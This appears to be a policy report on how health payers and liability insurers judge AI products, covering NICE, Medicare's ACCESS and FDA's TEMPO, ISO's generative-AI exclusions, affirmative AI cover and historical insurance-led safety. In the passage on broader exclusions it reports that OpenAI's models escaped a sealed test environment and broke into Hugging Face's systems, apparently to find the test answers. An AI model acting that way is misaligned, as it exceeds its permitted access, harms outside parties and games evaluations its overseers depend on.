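NICE's decision on lung cancer software did not keep it out of hospitals, because NICE advises on evidence while another part of the public sector controlled the money and had other priorities. The government had already set up a £21 million fund for AI in diagnosis, and in October 2023, a month after NICE's recommendation, it named 64 hospital trusts that would receive money, largely for tools that analyse chest X-rays and CT scans. The purchases made it possible to study the software in use, but an evaluation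 led by University College London found that about a third of the participating trusts were still not using their tools in June 2025, mainly because of slow contracting, old computer systems and overstretched staff.

### Paying for results in ACCESS and TEMPO

Two American schemes, both announced in December 2025, take a different approach to evidence. The first, a Medicare payment model called ACCESS, began in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years. It pays organisations that use technology to care for people with chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, long-term joint or back pain and depression. Each organisation can choose its own mix of staff, devices and software. It receives regular payments for each patient, but the full amount depends on measurable results, such as lower blood pressure or less pain.

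The second scheme is an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which covers digital devices used within ACCESS. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It may not enforce certain requirements for their devices, including authorisation before sale. In return, the makers must collect data on how the devices perform in real use and share it with the agency.

ACCESS mostly moves Medicare's test of benefit from before payment to after it. An organisation that chooses an ineffective app will probably achieve worse results and lose part of its income, so it has a reason to ask makers for good evidence. The AI proposal is meant to give deployers a similar reason. ACCESS is stricter about poor results than Germany's provisional listing, which lets a maker keep its first-year revenue even if the app fails.

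But the new test is also weaker in one way, because it has no comparison group. Payment depends on how an organisation's own patients change, so Medicare could pay for improvements that the technology did not cause. Many people who enrol when their blood pressure is high will have lower readings later even without the technology, and some will have started a new drug. Organisations might also prefer patients who are likely to improve.

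TEMPO relaxes the usual safety requirement by letting patients use a device, and Medicare pay for care that involves it, before the FDA has completed the review that Medicare normally waits for. The pilot limits the risk by keeping the number of products small and requiring data from their makers. However, rare harms are hard to detect from measures such as average blood pressure. An app that gave dangerous advice to one patient in 5,000 could still help an organisation meet every payment target.

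Federal health programmes are under political pressure to pay for AI sooner. In December 2025, the US health department asked for public comment on how to speed up the use of AI in care. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, the request raised the concern that federal health programmes could become a bottleneck. Speeding up adoption conflicts with the tighter rules for inpatient add-on payments, so Medicare is asking for more evidence in one programme and less in another.

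### Benefit, safety and what hospitals bought anyway

Nearly all the refusals were about benefit. All 16 apps removed from the German directory were removed because their makers could not prove a benefit for care. CMS will withhold add-on payments from products that do not improve on existing treatment. Premera's refusal to cover Canvas Dx, the autism app, was also about benefit. NICE's decision on chest X-rays came closest to a refusal for lack of safety evidence, because it was partly about missed cancers and unnecessary scans.

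Payers concentrate on benefit partly because they expect a regulator to have already assessed safety. Benefit and safety are also harder to separate for a diagnostic tool than for a drug. If software misses a cancer, the patient loses a benefit and suffers a harm, so a good accuracy study provides evidence about both. Many AI products outside medicine have no regulator that checks them before sale, so a deployer that copied only the payers' test of benefit would leave safety unexamined.

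Hospitals have meanwhile bought a great deal of AI without payers reimbursing them separately for it. Using a national survey, Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, most often supplied by their electronic health records company. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. A large Swedish study of breast screening showed that good trials of medical AI are possible, but these hospitals evidently did not insist on one. MedScout found that a shortage of radiologists was leading hospitals to buy imaging AI to handle more scans.

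The best-known example of such a purchase is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of health record software, offered it to its customers, and hundreds of hospitals used it. No health insurer had to approve the model because nobody billed for it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the findings but later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

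## Are liability insurers refusing to cover AI, and on what grounds?

If a hospital relied on Epic's sepsis model, missed an infection and was sued, its liability insurer might have to pay. Liability insurers therefore have money at stake in many AI purchases that no health payer reviews. In 2026 dozens of American insurers sought permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, while a smaller number sold insurance for those losses.

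### Silent cover

Most business policies do not mention AI. If a company's chatbot defames someone, the company's general liability policy may pay as it would if an employee had written the words, because nothing in the policy excludes it. Lawyers call this kind of cover "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

Insurers want to end silent cover mainly because they never charged for it. According to CSIS, Lockton Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers were not modelling or pricing AI risks. An insurer that has not estimated its AI losses cannot know how much to set aside for them.

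The amount at stake is uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that silent cover makes up most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. CSIS gives the report's figure as more than 90%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, sells AI insurance and stands to gain customers if businesses stop trusting their existing policies. The 37 authors also include staff of large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every author endorses every claim.

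Silent cover is also risky for customers, who may not learn whether they have it until they make a claim. CSIS points to a Delaware ruling from February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. The lawsuits were not about generative AI, but the ruling shows how much a company can lose by relying on policy wording that wasn't written for its problem.

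### The three standard clauses

An AI exclusion is a clause that removes losses connected with AI from what a liability insurer covers. The best-known examples come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use its forms. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three clauses on generative AI, described in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*:

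| Clause | Policy it attaches to | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as defamation. A products and completed operations policy covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished. All three clauses are optional, so an insurer can use the broad general liability clause, use the narrow one and keep covering physical harm, or leave its policies as they are.

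The clauses define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. This clearly covers a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers a hospital model that produces only a risk score. A score is arguably a response.

The words "arising out of" are also open to dispute. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft part of a design and the finished product injured someone, the insurer and the customer could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. Lyons expects a new generation of lawsuits over such questions.

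These clauses do not affect other kinds of policy. A business may still have cover for a data breach under its cyber policy, or for bad professional advice under its professional liability policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover for now.

### Broader exclusions

Some insurers have written their own, much wider clauses. W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, whether or not the AI is generative.

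CSIS argues that the word "alleged" could let a plaintiff's lawyer strip a business of its cover simply by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The Berkley wording also applies to company statements about AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, explains that an executive would have no cover if investors sued them for exaggerating the company's AI or for disclosing too little about it.

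Fenwick reports that several insurers have put absolute AI exclusions into policies that protect directors, employers and the managers of benefit plans. One AI system can lead to claims under several of these policies. For instance, a biased hiring tool could lead to a discrimination claim against the employer and a separate claim against its directors. If each insurer narrows its policy independently, the business may not be covered by any of them.

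John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting more exclusions, these ones for AI agents. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover damage done by the company's own AI agent.

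### Filing a clause and using it

American insurers generally need state regulators' approval to change their standard wording. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed such requests, mostly for the ISO clauses. CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W. R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax Financial among them.

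Approval allows an insurer to attach the clause to its policies but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought wider use would probably follow the filings, but said nobody would know how wide until policies came up for renewal.

For their September 2026 report *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, read insurers' filings and sorted the market into insurers that exclude AI losses, insurers that expressly cover them, and insurers that do neither. The last group was the largest, but they identified it by elimination and had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO clauses.

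Filings can also understate how far insurers have withdrawn from covering AI. Surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, generally do not need approval for their policy wording, and some already use AI exclusions. Other insurers may reduce cover without a conspicuous exclusion, by narrowing definitions or changing the basic policy form, as Fenwick describes.

A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reproduced by CSIS, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". Many of those combinations would probably be excluded even if AI were not involved, because each policy covers only certain kinds of loss. Patent claims, for instance, are covered by specialist intellectual property policies. The table is therefore better evidence of how narrow each policy is than of how many insurers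 have withdrawn from AI.

### What triggers a refusal

The ISO clauses apply whenever generative AI causes a loss of the listed kind, regardless of the evidence for the product's safety. A medical chatbot tested in several good trials would lose the same cover as an untested one.

The main difference from a medical coverage decision is that an AI developer cannot run a study to escape an exclusion that covers the whole technology. Under the five Blue Cross criteria, a manufacturer can find out what evidence is missing, run a trial and ask again. The AI exclusions are closer to Health Net's later contract, which excluded breast cancer transplants by name.

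Safety evidence could still matter earlier, when the insurer decides whether to attach the clause to a customer's policy. Underwriters, the staff who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, might leave it off for a business with well-tested products. Underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, ask structured questions about a customer's AI governance as a condition of cover.

Insurers do not seem to generally make coverage depend on how a company governs its AI. An industry figure interviewed in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* listed questions that insurers are considering, such as whether a company has an AI policy and trains its staff, but could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion. These questions are about the company's procedures, so good answers would not show how often its chatbot gives dangerous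 advice.

### The reasons insurers give

The Geneva Association judged generative AI against nine traditional criteria for whether a risk is insurable. It did worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer can find out (Geneva Association).

Insurers have little loss history to price AI risks from. CSIS illustrates the problem with cases ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because an insurer could price these two risks separately. Air Canada's case was about wrong information given to a customer, and Anthropic's was about how it obtained books for training. But even within one kind of loss, an insurer would have few past claims to work from, and the products behind them may have changed.

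US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The figure comes from a report produced with Testudo, another seller of AI insurance. It measures growth from the technology's earliest years, so it indicates little about how much a typical business should expect to lose.

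Insurers also worry that losses could hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer should expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and fail together, the long-run average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when they fail.

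Dependence on a few model makers makes this more likely. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An industry report summarised in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* calls this shared dependence the most challenging risk for insurers. Romanosky and Robinson also raise the possibility of a "legal shock", in which a court ruling suddenly makes a common business practice grounds for lawsuits against many companies.

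Finally, insurers often cannot see how a customer uses AI. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers collected little information about AI use and that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups and different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

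Safety evidence could most directly address two of these reasons, the lack of loss history and the lack of information. Good test results might let an insurer estimate how often a product fails. Testing might also make a rare failure shared by a thousand customers less likely, but it would not remove that danger.

### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

Romanosky and Robinson also examined what has gone wrong with generative AI so far, using one public database of incidents and another of lawsuits.

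Of 713 incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, including fake audio and video of real people. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models, so most were not about anything an AI product had done to a customer or bystander.

These figures are a poor match for the losses that the ISO clauses exclude. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that businesses using AI "barely register" in the data. Safety evidence about deployed products would also have done little to prevent many of the recorded harms. A hospital's tests of its chatbot cannot stop a fraudster from making a deepfake, and they do not affect whether the developer had permission to use a book.

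But deployers may have had more losses than the records show. Deepfakes of famous people make the news, while a company's quiet settlement with an injured customer may never appear in a public database. RAND cautions that the incidents in such databases have not been fully confirmed.

Insurers' own records have a similar gap. Businesses put AI second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of their concerns, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in its claims data (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz attributes this to insurers recording many AI losses as cyber, directors' or product liability claims, and to employees often using AI tools without telling anyone. Michael Daum, who leads its AI claims centre, called confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but it is hard to show that AI losses are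 large without records that identify them.

### Insurance that expressly covers AI

Affirmative AI cover is insurance that expressly covers stated losses caused by AI. Several sellers offer it, on quite different terms:

| Seller | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (since 2018) | A model that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer set the target in advance |
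| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, after certification |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits over generative AI, including injury, defamation and copyright | For businesses that use other companies' AI, not for developers |
| AXA XL (since October 2024) | Corrupted training data, infringement of rights in training data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models |

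Other insurers have added AI to existing products. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a May 2026 survey of the market, lists AI liability cover for small businesses from Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, and a programme backed by Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re for Google Cloud customers.

Chubb is thus among both the insurers that want to exclude AI and those that sell cover for it. These positions can be consistent, because an insurer may be willing to cover AI at a separate price for customers it has chosen, but not to include it free in every general policy.

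Only some sellers require evidence about a product before insuring it. AIUC requires certification against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, with outside testing every quarter. Munich Re insured an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating it. These arrangements are the closest liability insurance has come to a medical coverage decision, because the seller could refuse a product with poor results. Testudo instead promotes its policy as free of "invasive, time-consuming audits". A business that doesn't want to test its AI can therefore look for a less demanding insurer, much as breast cancer patients could point to insurers that already paid for transplants.

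The coverage limits are small for a large company. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, which is far more than the specialist sellers offer but still little against claims worth billions. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance available, and disclosed that its insurance had not covered the full cost of the copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

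It is also unclear how many businesses will buy AI cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But those answers don't commit them to buying it. The head of CRC Specialty, an insurance distributor, said in October that it might take real losses to sell the product (Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). The Geneva Association also found more interest among businesses that used AI heavily or had experienced a serious incident. If those are the main buyers, insurers will have to charge more, which could put off other businesses.

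### Are insurers regulating by withdrawal?

In September 2026, CSIS published the fullest argument against the exclusions. Its author, Gregory Allen, points out that insurers have often made earlier technologies safer by attaching conditions to cover. Fire insurers founded the body that writes America's main fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests. Allen argues that most insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" with AI, because they discourage businesses from using it but don't tell them what would make it insurable.

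Allen makes four proposals:

1. The federal standards agency NIST should run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots do with near misses, while the law would require reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. State and federal officials should agree on how broad exclusions may be, map the gaps in cover, and set a date by which insurers must declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
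3. Congress should prepare a fund for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. Developers and insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, and the government only after that.
4. Governments should license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Connecticut has already authorised up to five, in a pilot due to start in July 2027.

The fourth proposal came from Fathom, a non-profit that paid for the research. CSIS discloses this, and the proposal may still be good, but it is not surprising that the paper favours it.

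Allen describes the exclusions accurately, since they contain no condition that a careful business could meet. The claim that insurers are already regulating AI in this way is weaker, because RAND found that most insurers had taken no position, and approved clauses do not restrict anyone until insurers add them to policies. Many businesses have not yet lost cover, but the paper itself warns that the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

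Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already cover much AI liability and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Their first point depends on insurers continuing to cover AI under policies that don't mention it, which the new exclusions would end. Allen replies that three of the four proposals would help the new market develop sooner, and that the catastrophe fund would cost nothing if nobody needed it.

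A second reply is that exclusions correct the mistake of covering a risk that insurers had not priced. An insurer that keeps doing so may become unable to pay its other customers' claims. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary for this reason, but add that exclusions leave businesses without help when businesses most need it. They propose affirmative cover, which they believe could reach billions of dollars per business by 2030 if insurers share data and test products before insuring them.

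They have a commercial interest in that remedy, but their report also advises insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet bear, such as losses from the failure of an outside model provider. A hospital insured on those terms could claim for mistakes in its own use of an AI product, but not for a defect in the underlying model that affected thousands of other customers on the same day.

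## Would refusing insurance work as refusing payment does?

A business can still use an AI product that its liability insurer won't cover, but a patient usually goes without a treatment that a health payer refuses. The two kinds of refusal also differ in other ways:

| | Health payer | Liability insurer |
|---|---|---|
| What it withholds | The price of the treatment | Payment of claims if the product harms someone |
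| Who suffers if the product fails | The payer's own member | Usually someone who has no contract with the insurer |
| What it gains by refusing | It saves the cost of the treatment | It avoids possible claims but may lose a premium |
| What it can observe | Published trials, and a bill for each use | Answers on an application form, and claims after something has gone wrong |
| Whether people can use the product anyway | Only if someone else pays | Yes, if the business accepts the risk |

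Many AI products are cheap or free, unlike transplants for breast cancer. A clinic's staff could start using a chatbot without outside funding, so an insurer can discourage them only by making the clinic worry about what a mistake would cost.

A payer saves money when it refuses to cover a treatment, but a liability insurer loses income when it turns a customer away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums for technology errors and omissions insurance at 0.3% to 3% of the most the policy will pay. This insurance pays when a technology company's mistake costs a client money. An insurer that turned away a customer who wanted $10 million of cover would lose $30,000 to $300,000 in premiums. Insurers therefore have more reason than payers to accept a doubtful product, especially if a competitor would take the customer. Adding an AI exclusion to a general policy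 costs less, because the insurer keeps the premium unless the customer leaves.

Mistaken refusals also hurt different people. A payer's mistaken refusal means a patient misses a treatment that works, while if a liability insurer refuses and the business goes ahead anyway, the business may be unable to pay people injured by the product.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployer is considering an AI product that would earn it $300,000 a year. The product has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster for which the deployer would owe $50 million, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Testing would cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance of disaster to 0.2%, lowering the expected loss to $100,000 a year.

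A large firm with $200 million in assets would have to pay the whole $50 million. A small firm with $5 million can lose only what it has. For an uninsured firm:

expected cost = chance of disaster × damages or assets, whichever is smaller

The small firm's expected cost without tests is therefore only $50,000 a year. The table shows each firm's expected annual gain or loss under three arrangements. Under the third, the law requires full cover, and the insurer sees the test results and charges a premium of the expected loss plus 20%.

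| | Large firm, no tests | Large firm, tests | Small firm, no tests | Small firm, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at no extra charge | $300,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| No cover | −$200,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $190,000 |
| Compulsory cover priced on test results | −$300,000 | $80,000 | −$300,000 | $80,000 |

With silent cover, both firms do best by using the product untested. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the large firm will use the product only after testing it, and would not use it at all if no useful test existed. Because a solvent firm bears its own losses under an exclusion, the exclusion can lead it to gather safety evidence even if the exclusion applies regardless of that evidence.

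The small firm keeps operating without tests, because they would cost it $100,000 and save it only $40,000. If the disaster happens, its victims will be left with $45 million in uncompensated losses. Compulsory cover is the only one of the three arrangements that leads the small firm to run tests.

Real firms are less calculating than this. The small firm's owners may be careful because they don't want to lose their business. The large firm may misjudge the risk. If it believed the chance of disaster was 0.1%, it would expect to lose only $50,000 a year and would use the product untested and uninsured. An insurer with a better estimate could correct that mistake through the price it charged, but only if the firm had to buy insurance or wanted to.

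Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Trout reports strong evidence of this problem in studies of environmental harm. He cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

### The case for insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a well-known case for regulation by insurance in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compared insurers to regulators because both must work out where harm occurs and which precautions are worth taking. An insurer can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, charge careful customers less, inspect their premises and teach them safer methods. It can also fund safety research or lobby for rules that bind everyone, as American car insurers did for airbags. Insurers do this for profit, because once they have sold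 a policy, they keep the money they would have paid for any accident they prevent.

But insurance also makes people less careful, since they no longer bear the full cost of their accidents. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their efforts outweigh this effect, which is called moral hazard. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and another in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. The drivers in the second study had volunteered in return for a possible discount and were already safer than average, so monitoring might improve other drivers' safety less.

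Trout argues that insurers can improve on a firm's own decisions only if something already distorts those decisions, such as limited assets, a race for customers or overconfidence. When a product injures its buyers, the firm has another reason to be careful, because buyers avoid products they know are dangerous. Insurers can therefore add most when accidents are rare, very large and harmful to outsiders. By this reasoning, insurers would add less to the safety of the ordinary AI products that banks and hospitals buy than to the safety of the most powerful models. However, many buyers of AI cannot judge a product's safety, so they put little pressure on sellers to be careful.

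### Competition, poor data and missing liability

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue, among other objections, that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can benefit by offering that customer a lower premium. Abraham and Schwarcz are more hopeful about specialist insurers and about mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders.

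*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Schwarcz and the cyber policy scholar Josephine Wolff, applies similar doubts to AI. They accept that insurers may learn to predict self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide. But a chatbot's bad advice or an AI agent's mistaken payment may never become public. Most insurers lack the staff to examine a complex AI system, and brokers and customers will press them to keep assessments light. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to base premiums on crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, as they do in cyber insurance.

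In the worked example, suppose the insurer cannot see test results and charges every firm $200,000. A firm then gains $100,000 a year if it skips the tests and nothing if it does them, so firms skip them. The insurer expects to lose $300,000 a year on each customer as a result. If it raises the premium enough to cover its losses, no firm will find the product worth using, including firms that would have tested it.

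Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude premiums discourage reckless expansion because they rise with the scale of a firm's AI use. This may be true, but it does not help a scheme meant to reward safety evidence. Trout's stronger reply is that an insurer can test a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

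Insurers can also reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. The insurer may pay out less, but the company does not learn how to prevent the next attack. Trout, who is otherwise much more hopeful than Schwarcz and Wolff, considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail.

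A health payer can refuse a treatment without showing that anyone is at fault, but a liability insurer loses money only if a victim can hold its customer responsible. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a Californian policy report, argues that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs of their risks unless the law makes them liable.

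Often it would not, because companies may not be liable for the harm their AI products cause. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that software companies disclaim all liability in their contracts, although courts long ago rejected similar disclaimers for physical products. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Some harms, such as the gradual decline of local newspapers, have so many causes that nobody could sue over them. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI, who is otherwise optimistic about liability, concedes that it gives companies too little reason to fund safety research that would benefit their competitors.

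Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests in advance. They admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

### Electrical testing and anaesthesia

American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was creating new fire hazards. The laboratory developed standards and certified equipment that met them. According to Trout and colleagues, its mark became the test of whether equipment was insurable and later part of the law. Of the historical cases, this one most resembles medical technology assessment, because a shared body examined each product and a manufacturer whose product failed could improve the design and try again.

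It is hard to tell how many fires the laboratory prevented, because cities were adopting electrical codes and manufacturers were gaining experience in the same decades. The laboratory's history is also weak evidence about liability insurers. A property insurer pays for a fire in its customer's building whether or not anyone is to blame, so it has a reason to care about faulty wiring even if no court would hold the manufacturer responsible.

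Anaesthesia is a better test of liability insurance. Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose sharply in the 1970s. Insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society later began the Closed Claims Project, which pooled confidential records of settled claims to find out what had gone wrong and recommend safer methods. Doctors who followed the recommendations paid 15% to 25% less for insurance.

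Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. The second drop doesn't by itself show that anaesthesia became safer, because the share would also fall if patients made more claims for minor injuries.

The project began only in the mid-1980s, so it cannot explain any earlier improvement. Hospitals were also adopting pulse oximeters, which continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and anaesthetists had better drugs and training. The insurers probably still helped, but by sharing claims data that showed which accidents better monitoring could have prevented, and by giving discounts to doctors who used such monitoring, rather than by refusing to insure anyone.

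### Nuclear power

A lack of insurance did hold back nuclear power. American electricity companies largely stayed out of the industry in its early years because they could not buy affordable cover. Like the large firm in the example, they had a great deal to lose.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 without waiting for evidence that reactors were safe. The act made clear who would be liable after an accident, required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. State legislatures later overrode health insurers in a similar way by requiring them to pay for transplants to treat breast cancer.

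The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more to insure those it rates as riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a 1975 government report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums include an allowance for profit and uncertainty, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed.

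After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires its members to join the institute. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a company did not heed the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two most senior executives then lost their jobs.

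Critical safety incidents at American plants have since become more than ten times rarer, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator knew that another accident could ruin the industry. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement would have happened without the insurers.

### Cyber insurance

Of the four cases, cyber insurance is the most relevant to AI, because the risk changes quickly, most customers can choose whether to buy cover, and many insurers compete for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe the hopes people once had for it. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The department expected insurers to learn from claims which security measures worked and to offer discounts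 to companies that used them.

Instead, insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if some old accounts lacked it. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, the government passed a law to collect incident data itself.

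The insurers still made money. In 2017, a year of two major global cyberattacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Trout takes such figures as evidence that insurers priced the overall risk fairly well. The same figures also fit Schwarcz and Wolff's view that an insurer can stay profitable without making its customers safer.

Trout attributes the later losses to the COVID-19 pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home. That may explain much of what happened in 2020 and 2021, but the surge had already begun in 2019.

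The strongest evidence in the insurers' favour is the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making it an industry standard after the 2010s. Trout and colleagues think firmer minimum requirements could have spread it much earlier and lessened the ransomware surge, which implies that insurers were slow. The attacks also gave companies a good reason to adopt it, so the insurers' share of the credit is uncertain.

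In the other three cases, insurers acted together through a shared laboratory, pooled claims or a joint nuclear insurer. Major cyber insurers started a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. This pattern fits Abraham and Schwarcz's argument about competition, though four cases are too few to prove it.

### Losses too large to insure

A serious AI disaster could be too expensive for any private insurer. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. The largest single policies Trout found pay out a few billion dollars. All American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, which also has to cover their other risks. By one estimate Trout cites, the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion.

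For a large enough disaster, even the richest developer is like the small firm in the example. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster got worse. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) discusses applying them to smaller harms that point to a catastrophic risk. Trout objects that courts would struggle to identify such harms and that the size of the awards might be unconstitutional.

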